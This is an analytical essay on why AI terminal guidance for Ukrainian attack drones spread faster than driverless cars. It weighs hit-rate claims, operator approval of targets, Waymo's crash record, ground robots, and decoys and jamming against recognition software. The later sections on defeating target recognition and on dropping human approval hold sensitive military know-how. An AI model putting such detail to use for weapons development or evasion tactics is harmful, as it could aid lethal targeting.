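The software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres to the target, according to Bondar in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. At 70 miles an hour, that takes 3 to 32 seconds. By the summer of 2025, NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module for other firms' drones, had extended the distance to 2 kilometres, or about a minute of flight.

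A dive this short can succeed with software that would be far too unreliable to drive a car. If the software had a 1 percent chance of losing the target each second, it would still complete a 20-second dive 82 percent of the time, slightly better than the 80 percent that Russell calls perfectly adequate. A taxi with a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake each second would get through only about one in 400 ten-minute rides. The dive needs roughly 99 percent reliability per second, while Russell's taxi driver needs 99.999999 percent.

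The software also has to follow only one object, and it can steer towards that object without knowing what it is. The New York Times watched NORDA test this in western Ukraine with an unarmed drone and a black SUV. The test pilot placed a cursor on the moving car, selected the lock and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the car, and he took over again just before it would have hit. They repeated this for half an hour, and the driver never managed to shake the drone off. When the pilot turned the drone to face the van he was sitting in, the software briefly offered to lock onto the van too.

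The test was much easier than combat. The car moved slowly on an otherwise empty road in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way. In traffic, the software would have had to tell the car apart from others that looked like it.

Finally, the drone does not have to survive. It is meant to collide with something, so it never has to stop, land or protect a passenger. The plans of The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, suggest how much easier this makes automation. The company told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five steps towards full autonomy, and the only one already in use at the front. The remaining steps, in order, were dropping a bomb and keeping the drone for another mission, choosing targets automatically, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing automatically.

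The final approach is harder when the drone has to hit one particular part of a target. In early 2025, the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has attacked many Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself, but people still did most of the steering at the end. One operator told Bondar that, more than 1,250 kilometres from its launch site, the drone has to come in against the wind and get past pipes and other structures.

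### The claim that guidance quadruples success

The most widely quoted hit rates come from the same study. Drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She described the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From 10 percent, the gain would be seven- to eightfold.

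If each shot independently has a chance p of hitting, the chance of at least one hit in n shots is 1 − (1 − p)^n. We can use this to check whether the number of drones is consistent with the percentages. The table shows how many hand-flown drones a crew would need to match one guided drone's chance of a hit.

| Success rate of a hand-flown drone | To match one guided drone at 70% | To match one guided drone at 80% |
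|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 16 |
| 15% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 8 |

The figure of eight or nine drones is close to what the formula predicts. If each hand-flown drone succeeds 15 percent of the time, eight of them have a 73 percent chance of at least one hit and nine have a 77 percent chance, while one guided drone has about a 75 percent chance. Two guided drones would have a 94 percent chance, and it would take about 17 hand-flown drones to match that. The numbers also fit a crew that launches one drone at a time and stops after a hit. With a success rate of 10 to 20 percent, the crew would use between five and ten drones on average, and with a rate of 70 to 80 percent, fewer than one and a half.

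The figures are consistent, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because anyone could have calculated the number of drones from the percentages.

The calculation also leaves out common-cause failures, such as jamming, that can stop every drone sent at a target. Suppose jammers stop all hand-flown drones at half of the targets, and each drone sent at the other half has a 30 percent chance of hitting. The average hit rate is still 15 percent, but the chance that at least one of nine drones hits falls from 77 percent to (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7^9), or 48 percent. Sending more hand-flown drones at a jammed target like Borysivka achieves nothing. Terminal guidance removes this common cause of failure, so it can help more there than any number of extra drones.

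### How much to trust the figures

The 70 to 80 percent figure does not come from a controlled trial of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance. Some of Bondar's interviewees make the equipment and profit if the army buys more of it. Crews may also use guided drones on different missions from unguided ones. Teams with Bumblebees, for example, fly them only on important missions, mainly against artillery and supply vehicles. And if the rate counts only drones whose pilots locked on to a target, it leaves out those that crashed or got lost on the way.

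The starting point of 10 to 20 percent is for ordinary pilots. Front-line operators told Bondar that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If guidance raised highly skilled pilots to 70 or 80 percent, their success rate would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Beginners benefit most, and they can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

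A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This need not contradict Bondar, because a skilled pilot may well steer better than the software when the signal is clear, but will miss more often than the software if the signal keeps failing.

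A "hit" also doesn't always destroy the target. Operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily the weak spot. In April 2025 a Bumblebee hit a Russian armoured vehicle covered in anti-drone protection, and the vehicle kept moving until a second Bumblebee stopped it. If success means destroying the target, the success rate must be lower than 70 to 80 percent. The rate for hand-flown drones would fall less under this stricter definition, because a good pilot can aim at the weak spot.

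Later figures are mixed. The Bumblebee's maker claimed a direct-hit rate of more than 70 percent in a sales pamphlet quoted in *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of the full New York Times article. The figure agrees with Bondar's, but it comes from the seller.

The Fourth Law's module did worse in combat than in testing. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, all ten trial launches hit, which would support a reliability of at least 74 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a Ukrainian brigade that bought 100 of the modules reported success in only about half of the first 20 combat uses. Ten hits in 20 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. The company told Litnarovych, a writer for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, that its system made strikes two to four times as effective. From a baseline of 10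 to 15 percent, that would mean 20 to 60 percent, also below Bondar's figure.

The module would be worth its price even if drones carrying it hit only half the time. It costs less than $100, well under a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. An army whose ordinary drones hit 15 percent of the time spends the price of 6.7 drones on each hit. If it paid 10 percent more per drone and hit half the time, it would spend the price of 2.2. Russell's claim that a weapon can miss half the time and still be useful looks right in this case. But people choose the targets for these weapons, so the figures don't measure wrongful attacks.

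### From "raw" technology to 10,000 Hornets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Russia's Lancet, an attack drone with an automatic target lock, had shown faults in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing automatic guidance for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. He said that his drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres away, half the average range that Bondar had reported two months earlier.

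The figures available at the time supported the institute's view. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024. Bondar could confirm AI guidance on only 10,000 of them, about 0.5%, though she thought the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or roughly a million.

Adoption sped up soon afterwards, although known deliveries are far below a million. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy began mass production of an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's guidance built in. By the end of the year NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 modules to front-line units and X-Drone more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. NORDA's test with the SUV suggests that makers had also made progress with moving targets. In April 2026 a source close to the Bumblebee's manufacturer, now called Perennial Autonomy, confirmed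 that the company had sent Ukraine tens of thousands of the drones (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

The biggest change in 2026 was the spread of guidance to middle-strike drones, above all the Hornet. Ukrainian units have used this small fixed-wing attack drone, also made by Perennial Autonomy, since early 2026 to hunt supply trucks far behind the front. The Azov corps modified it to fly up to 250 kilometres, five times its original range. In September a defence source told Rozouvan, for *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026), that Ukraine had sent more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or over 100 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine used as many Hornets in those three months as the total number of AI-guided drones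 that Bondar could identify among its orders for 2024.

The figure rests on one unnamed source, who gave no hit rate. Some outside evidence suggests that Hornets hit their targets. In the spring of 2026, a Ukrainian news platform counted at least 30 burnt-out heavy trucks beside the road from Donetsk to Mariupol and 15 on the highway from Rostov to Crimea. Kyiv Post, in *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines*, confirmed the location of 28 attack sites. But burnt trucks show only the successful attacks, and calculating a hit rate would also require the number of drones launched along those roads.

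The sceptical manufacturer had said in 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, and that the trouble was with small quadcopters at the front. The Hornet does not prove him wrong either, because the fastest growth in 2026 came with fixed-wing drones. A lorry on an open road is also larger and more distinctive than a soldier in a tree line, and the Russian drivers had not yet had much time to adapt, though some had begun painting stripes on their lorries to confuse the software.

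### Who picked the targets

The Hornet is an autonomous weapon system if its software, rather than an operator, chooses which truck to hit, and accounts differ on whether it does. According to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026), the onboard AI spots targets and steers to the strike by itself while sending video back to the operators. The defence ministry also describes middle-strike drones as recognising a target, locking on and diving, and doesn't mention anyone's approval.

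The operator has a larger role in accounts from the units. In a statement published by LB.ua (2026), the Azov corps spoke of attacking any objects "the pilot identifies as hostile". The German newspaper BILD, cited by UNITED24 Media, described footage in which the software highlights and ranks objects and an operator then approves the target.

The Azov officer whom Altman interviewed said that the software can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that his unit's policy is that only the operator decides to strike, because it does not want to rely too much on AI. The unit sends the drones along a stretch of road in what he called "hunting mode", with instructions about which vehicles and cargo have priority.

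So whether the same drone acts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether its crew uses the approval step, and nobody could tell afterwards from the burnt truck. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* examines what part AI played in the decision to strike, and reports that Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on how the drone is piloted. A source close to the company had told Rozouvan in April that the company does not support fully autonomous selection or engagement of targets. That is hard to reconcile with the Azov officer's account of what the software can do, unless the statement was only about how the company wants customers to use its drones.

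Operator approval also becomes harder to manage as the number of drones grows. The operator needs a working link when the target is chosen, perhaps 200 kilometres away, and can watch only a limited number of screens. The Azov officer said that letting the software do the work lets operators launch several drones at once and coordinate them better. An army that wants to use thousands of drones a month therefore has a reason to drop the approval step even where jamming is not a problem.

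There are more direct reports of Russian drones that attack without approval. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed a group of six Russian drones of a type that reportedly selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these a day in what looked like tests, according to the Institute for the Study of War. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia a year later, Ukrainian investigators found the object-recognition software still readable in the wreckage, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

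## What safe driving requires and how far it has come

The guidance software on an attack drone usually runs for less than a minute, tracking one object and steering the drone into it. The software in a driverless car has to avoid hitting anything for as long as the car is on the road, which may be most of the day.

### What the car has to do

Engineers usually divide driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception software turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including lanes, signals, vehicles and people. Prediction software estimates where those vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. The car repeats these steps many times a second. Some newer systems use a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions, but it still has to account for the car's surroundings and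 how other vehicles and people will move.

When a pedestrian stands at the kerb, the car has to detect her, judge how likely she is to step out, and decide whether to slow down. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that even a small error in predicting her path can lead to needless braking or a collision. A car can often drive well without copying what the driver in a recording did, so for *WOD-E2E*, a collection of difficult driving scenes from Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had experts score three possible paths from 0 to 10 at key moments.

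Because nobody on board can take over, the car also has to detect problems, such as a sensor fault or a blocked road, and reach a safe state.

### Why rare events dominate the work

Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. Their software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those. That left roughly one mile in 3,000. The scenes included a flock of birds, a falling scooter and furniture in the road.

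A car that could handle only ordinary scenes would therefore cope with 99.97 percent of its miles and still be far too dangerous. If it crashed once in every ten difficult miles, it would have 30 crashes per million miles, about seven times the rate for human drivers in the cities where Waymo first operated.

Rare events are also hard to learn from. A neural network improves by estimating, from batches of examples, which changes to its settings would make it perform better. If only a small fraction of the examples, ρ, contain anything dangerous, most of the batch adds noise to that estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions:

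variance using all the examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance counting only the dangerous ones

If one example in a million is dangerous, the estimate from all the data is at least a million times as noisy. Standard methods for rare categories handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in driving often exceed a million to 1. The problem gets worse as the car becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. In an earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) expected development costs to rise steeply as the remaining events became rarer. Developers therefore search their logs for such events, as Xu and colleagues did, and create more in simulation.

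An army that cares only about hitting targets can ignore events this rare. If 0.03 percent of attacks involved a scene that always made the drone fail, an 80 percent hit rate would drop to 79.98 percent. An army that also wants to avoid wrongful engagements has to account for rare events, because they include soldiers trying to surrender.

### Stopping a car and aborting an attack

A driverless car's basic fallback is to slow down, pull over and stop. This is usually safe, but not on a fast road or in front of a fire engine. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before releasing new software. One limits how often cars may stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded until someone retrieves them.

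On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars also froze and blocked traffic. The cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and Waymo blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo eventually had the fleet pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported.

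This was a common-cause failure, because all the cars depended on the same workers. A single car can sensibly ask for confirmation, and if 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help every two hours, four or five workers can keep up. But if a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs at least 100 workers. Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others, and an analysis published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, suggests that staff may therefore have to free particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen cars during an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

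A drone that loses its target can fly on or dive into an empty field, and the army loses one drone. Aborting can still be dangerous, because a falling warhead can hurt people, and it helps only if the software detects that something is wrong. The Lancet that swerved into a pile of debris in January 2024, for example, did not break off its attack. Still, an aborted attack usually counts as a miss, which armies tolerate better than any other failure, whereas a stopped car may cause a crash or delay an ambulance.

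### How companies made the problem smaller

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, so they do all the driving without supervision, but only within their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed for). Level 5 cars, which would drive under all conditions, don't yet exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers.

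Before Waymo opens in a new city, it maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. It planned to start this work in Germany in autumn 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A detailed map gives the car the expected positions of lanes, kerbs and signals, so the software can focus on whatever is moving or has changed.

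The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras can read signs and the colour of a traffic light, lidar uses laser pulses to measure distances precisely even in the dark, and radar measures speed and copes better with fog. Conditions that blind one kind of sensor often leave another working. A car can spread the cost of this equipment over years of fares, which an attack drone can't do because it flies only once.

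When a car encounters something confusing, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Rider-only miles, which are driven without a driver on board, can therefore still involve human help.

Waymo writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough to release. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some risk. Waymo predicts how often cars running the new software will crash and compares that rate with human drivers' crash rate. It also simulates conflicts that other road users cause, and compares the car's response with a modelled driver who is sober and always watching the road. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists.

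Managers can approve a release with restrictions, such as banning driving in dense fog, installing the software on only part of the fleet at first, or capping the number of miles it may drive. Expected harm is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven, so a mileage cap limits the harm if the crash rate is higher than predicted.

The main weakness of this process is that Waymo judges itself. Its own Safety Board approves both the numerical targets and the release, and Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets. Waymo acknowledged in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that the industry had no agreed way to make the case for release. Counting crashes after release is a better check.

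### From Google's project to fourteen cities

In 2009 Google started the self-driving car project that later became Waymo. By 2015 several companies had announced that they would mass-produce autonomous vehicles before 2020, but none did.

Early crash figures for self-driving cars aren't directly comparable with those for human drivers, because California made the testing companies report damage of any amount, and human drivers don't report every scrape. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that cars being tested there drove an average of 42,017 miles per accident between September 2014 and March 2017, compared with about 500,000 for conventional cars. Two IIHS researchers allowed for the difference in reporting in a 2017 study and found that Google's cars crashed 64 percent less often than human drivers.

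Waymo began running cars without test drivers around Phoenix after nearly a decade of work, 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. The public could use the driverless service there from 2020, according to IIHS. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a small scale, in 2024.

Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly at first, from about 0.3 million miles in 2021 to 0.5 million in 2022, then rose to 9 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. In September 2022, Liu and Feng wrote that autonomous vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, the fleet would drive more than 1,000 miles through difficult scenes every week.

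Waymo's driverless robotaxi service was open in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, the company announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### How often the cars crash

Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with any reported injury, or 82 percent fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened and 95 percent fewer in which somebody was seriously injured or killed.

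That still leaves about 180 injury crashes, about three of them serious, or one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. The count includes crashes that were other people's fault. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 expected from human drivers. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. These were only 48 percent below the number expected from human drivers, since careful driving does little to stop somebody else from running into the back of the car.

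Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers, and Waymo's total is just short of that distance.

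Waymo chose the benchmarks and did the calculations, although much of the method has passed peer review. Quartz reports that critics have called for more independent evaluations.

### The insurers' count

The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS paper by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). It started with the 1,692 crash reports that companies sent to the US road safety regulator about highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The paper then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris, and two that had no usable description. That left 736.

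They read each crash's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 159 qualified, including 79 marked "maybe", which they counted to avoid overstating the cars' safety. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. In 13 of the 15 front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, the other vehicle hit the Waymo.

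Reading descriptions is subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. But the researchers found a large difference even without correcting for crashes that human drivers fail to report, which would have made Waymo look better.

The results for individual cities are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

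### Why the human benchmarks differ

The two analyses agree fairly well about Waymo but much less about human drivers. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo cars, Waymo's figures to June 2026 | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo cars, IIHS figures for 2021–2024 | Human drivers, IIHS figures for 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
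| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | – | – |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is more than five times the IIHS figure. One reason is that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. This adjustment raises a rate of 1.27 to 1.87 (1.27 divided by 0.68). Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas have more crashes. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo was driving mainly in San Francisco.

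Each choice is defensible, and the size of the improvement depends on them. Comparing Waymo's own 0.67 with the adjusted IIHS figure of 1.87 gives a 64 percent reduction in San Francisco, rather than the 90 percent that Waymo reports. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but Waymo's cars still do much better than the IIHS benchmark, which is less than a third of the one Waymo uses.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody on board, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo points out that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82 percent. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were also on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. Waymo may have done more of its driving on slow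 streets, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

Both analyses cover mapped city streets without motorways or much snow, so they provide little evidence about driving elsewhere. They also cover only one company, Waymo. Its competitors don't publish enough mileage to calculate their crash rates, so Waymo's safety record is not evidence that every robotaxi is safe. And the benchmark is the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not by itself make a car "safe".

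### What the record means for Russell's comparison

Self-driving cars are being deployed without being flawless, although Russell wrote that such a car "cannot make any mistakes". Waymo is still expanding after its cars had about 180 injury crashes and jammed the streets during a blackout. UN and EU rules use human driving, not perfection, as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Public expectations may be stricter. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless" while accepting the human record.

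Russell's numerical standard is easier to meet than his wording suggests, but the number of nines means little without knowing which failures count. At an average of 25 miles per hour, one injury crash every 1.5 million miles is one every 215 million seconds, or slightly better than eight nines. This is about the level of his professional taxi driver and short of the nine nines he thought the public would want. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles come to about ten nines. But when Russell said that a car with six nines would kill its passenger once a month, he was counting deaths. By that measure, human drivers in America already achieve about ten nines, and cars with only nine nines would kill people more than ten times as often.

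Russell's argument holds up in part, because safe driving did take a long time to automate. Google's project took 11 years to offer the public rides without a driver, and most of the difficulty was in handling events that a weapon built only to hit things could ignore. Terminal guidance for drones went from "raw" to routine use far more quickly.

But terminal guidance only has to steer a weapon into its target. A weapon that searched a town for hours without a wrongful engagement would need much of the same work on rare events as safe driving does. Its designers would also find Waymo's methods harder to copy, because they rely on streets that change little from day to day and on other road users who mostly want to avoid a crash too.

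## How terrain, weather and opponents change the difficulty

Russell compares a weapon that usually flies with a car that has to stay on the road. The two machines work in very different surroundings as well as doing different jobs, so some of the difference in difficulty may have nothing to do with killing. Weapons that drive, and automated systems that protect people in the air or at sea, help to separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of the job.

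### Air and sea

A drone flying 100 metres above a field has almost nothing to run into, and it can usually fly straight to its destination. Fog, rain, snow and darkness are more of a problem. They make cameras and infrared sensors less useful, according to CSIS, and alternatives such as radar and microphones also have limits. Height can also be a disadvantage for a drone that navigates by camera. Drones made by Skydio, an American company, could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, because too few visual features on the ground were visible from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

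The open sea also has few obstacles, and there are no civilians under water. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) thought armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in such places, as long as they limited the weapons to a small area and a short time.

But Ukraine did not automate its boats first. In March 2025 CSIS listed sea and undersea vehicles, along with ground robots, as challenges still ahead, because they are more complex and expensive than small drones. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an uncrewed Ukrainian boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired on targets. People may have steered the boat remotely. An empty setting makes automation easier, but engineers also learn by losing prototypes,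 which costs least with small drones.

### Driving without roads

Ground robots are the closest military equivalent of driverless cars, and they are much less automated than drones. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely. A few months later, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to work on autonomous navigation for ground robots.

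People still steered most of these robots in April 2026, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). The robots' autonomous functions were mostly for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. This gives Russell some support, because software that helps find targets arrived before software that drives on the same machine. But highlighting a position is much easier than deciding whether to fire at it.

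According to RAND, Waymo's task of following traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings is already huge, and crossing a battlefield is "at least as complex". The computing power has to be either on the robot, which makes it more expensive, or elsewhere, which makes the robot depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes roads as "well-structured and highly predictable environments with limited obstacles" in its description of *RACER*, its programme for off-road driving. This fits poorly with the flocks of birds and falling scooters in Waymo's driving logs, unless DARPA mainly means the ground. A robotaxi can rely on the road to carry its weight, and most of its difficulty comes from other people. An off-road robot meets fewer people but has to detect whether the grass ahead hides a ditch.

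Human operators also find this difficult. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, recalls in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that he once spent nearly 40 minutes moving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras showed what its tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres and switched between cameras. Lost radio contact was his team's most common cause of failure.

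Ground robots have improved quickly since RAND's assessment. DARPA announced in *RACER’s finish line* (2026) that the programme was ending after years of trials with the Army and Marine Corps. According to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, its software can drive a vehicle across rough country at useful speeds without GPS or a detailed map. In one exercise a heavy robot opened a lane through a minefield, and in another smaller vehicles scouted ahead of an opposing force, but in neither was anyone trying to destroy the vehicles with live weapons.

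Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian National Guard unit's robot drove almost 20 kilometres by itself. The troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew spent the drive watching for mines and Russian drones. A few days later, Katola's *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026) described a longer mission by the Achilles brigade with equipment from Tencore. Tencore called it the world's first such operation, although in November it had said only that an earlier mission was "maybe" the first.

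Like Waymo, the National Guard maps the route before the machine drives it. This will be harder to keep doing at the front, where a single shell can crater the road and troops first need a way to scan the route without getting hit.

Combat is still a tiny share of what Ukrainian ground robots do. The robots completed more than 100,000 front-line missions between January and 20 August 2026. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of missions were for supply or evacuation and only 2 percent were for combat. When Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*), which perfect driving software would not have prevented.

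Armies accept high losses of robots for rescues as well as attacks. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Bidochko writes that Russian forces or the terrain destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and that the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. If each robot had a one in seven chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed about 66 percent of the time. The benefit of sending more machines, which Russell presents as an advantage of weapons, therefore applies to any mission in which a failure destroys only a machine. It would not apply to the return trip, when a failure could also kill the soldier on board.

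### What an opponent adds

Almost everyone on the opposing side of a battlefield gains by deceiving an autonomous weapon, whereas very few road users gain anything by deceiving a robotaxi, though a prankster could hold up a fake stop sign. CSIS describes jamming, as well as the inflatable tanks, fake artillery and elaborate camouflage that both armies in Ukraine use to mislead people and software.

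Decoys reduce the benefit of sending more weapons. If half the apparent tanks in an area are inflatable and the software can't tell the difference, a drone that hits 80 percent of what it attacks will hit a real tank only 40 percent of the time. If an army sends three drones at the same inflatable tank, they will almost certainly destroy it, but the enemy will lose only a decoy.

CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles for automatic target recognition, but also says the software can spot decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true, because the software may do well on decoys similar to those in its training data and poorly on new ones. An opponent who knows this has a reason to keep inventing new decoys.

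Opponents can also make rare failures common. A scene that always defeats the software hardly lowers the hit rate while it stays rare, but an enemy who discovers it can try to reproduce it everywhere. If a pattern of netting always defeats the software, an enemy who puts it on half of their trucks cuts an 80 percent hit rate to 40 percent, and one who puts it on all of them cuts it to zero. When a self-driving car handles a strange road scene badly, that failure does not make the scene more common.

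Skydio learned how much the opponent matters when its older X2 drone went to Ukraine. The company had designed it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, for wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 to develop a replacement that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

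### How recognition software goes out of date

Target recognition software learns from labelled examples and is most reliable on things that resemble them. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how such a model degrades when the world changes and nobody retrains it. Sometimes the images change, for example because soldiers weld metal cages onto their tanks. In other cases the correct label changes. If an enemy army adopts a new uniform, the software may still classify people wearing the old one as enemy soldiers.

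The usual test does not reveal this drop in accuracy. Developers commonly split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same months of the war, so a good score shows only that the model would have worked in those months. Colijn and Podar do not measure how fast accuracy falls in combat. The rate probably varies a lot, because soldiers can change their camouflage in an afternoon but a tank keeps its basic shape for decades.

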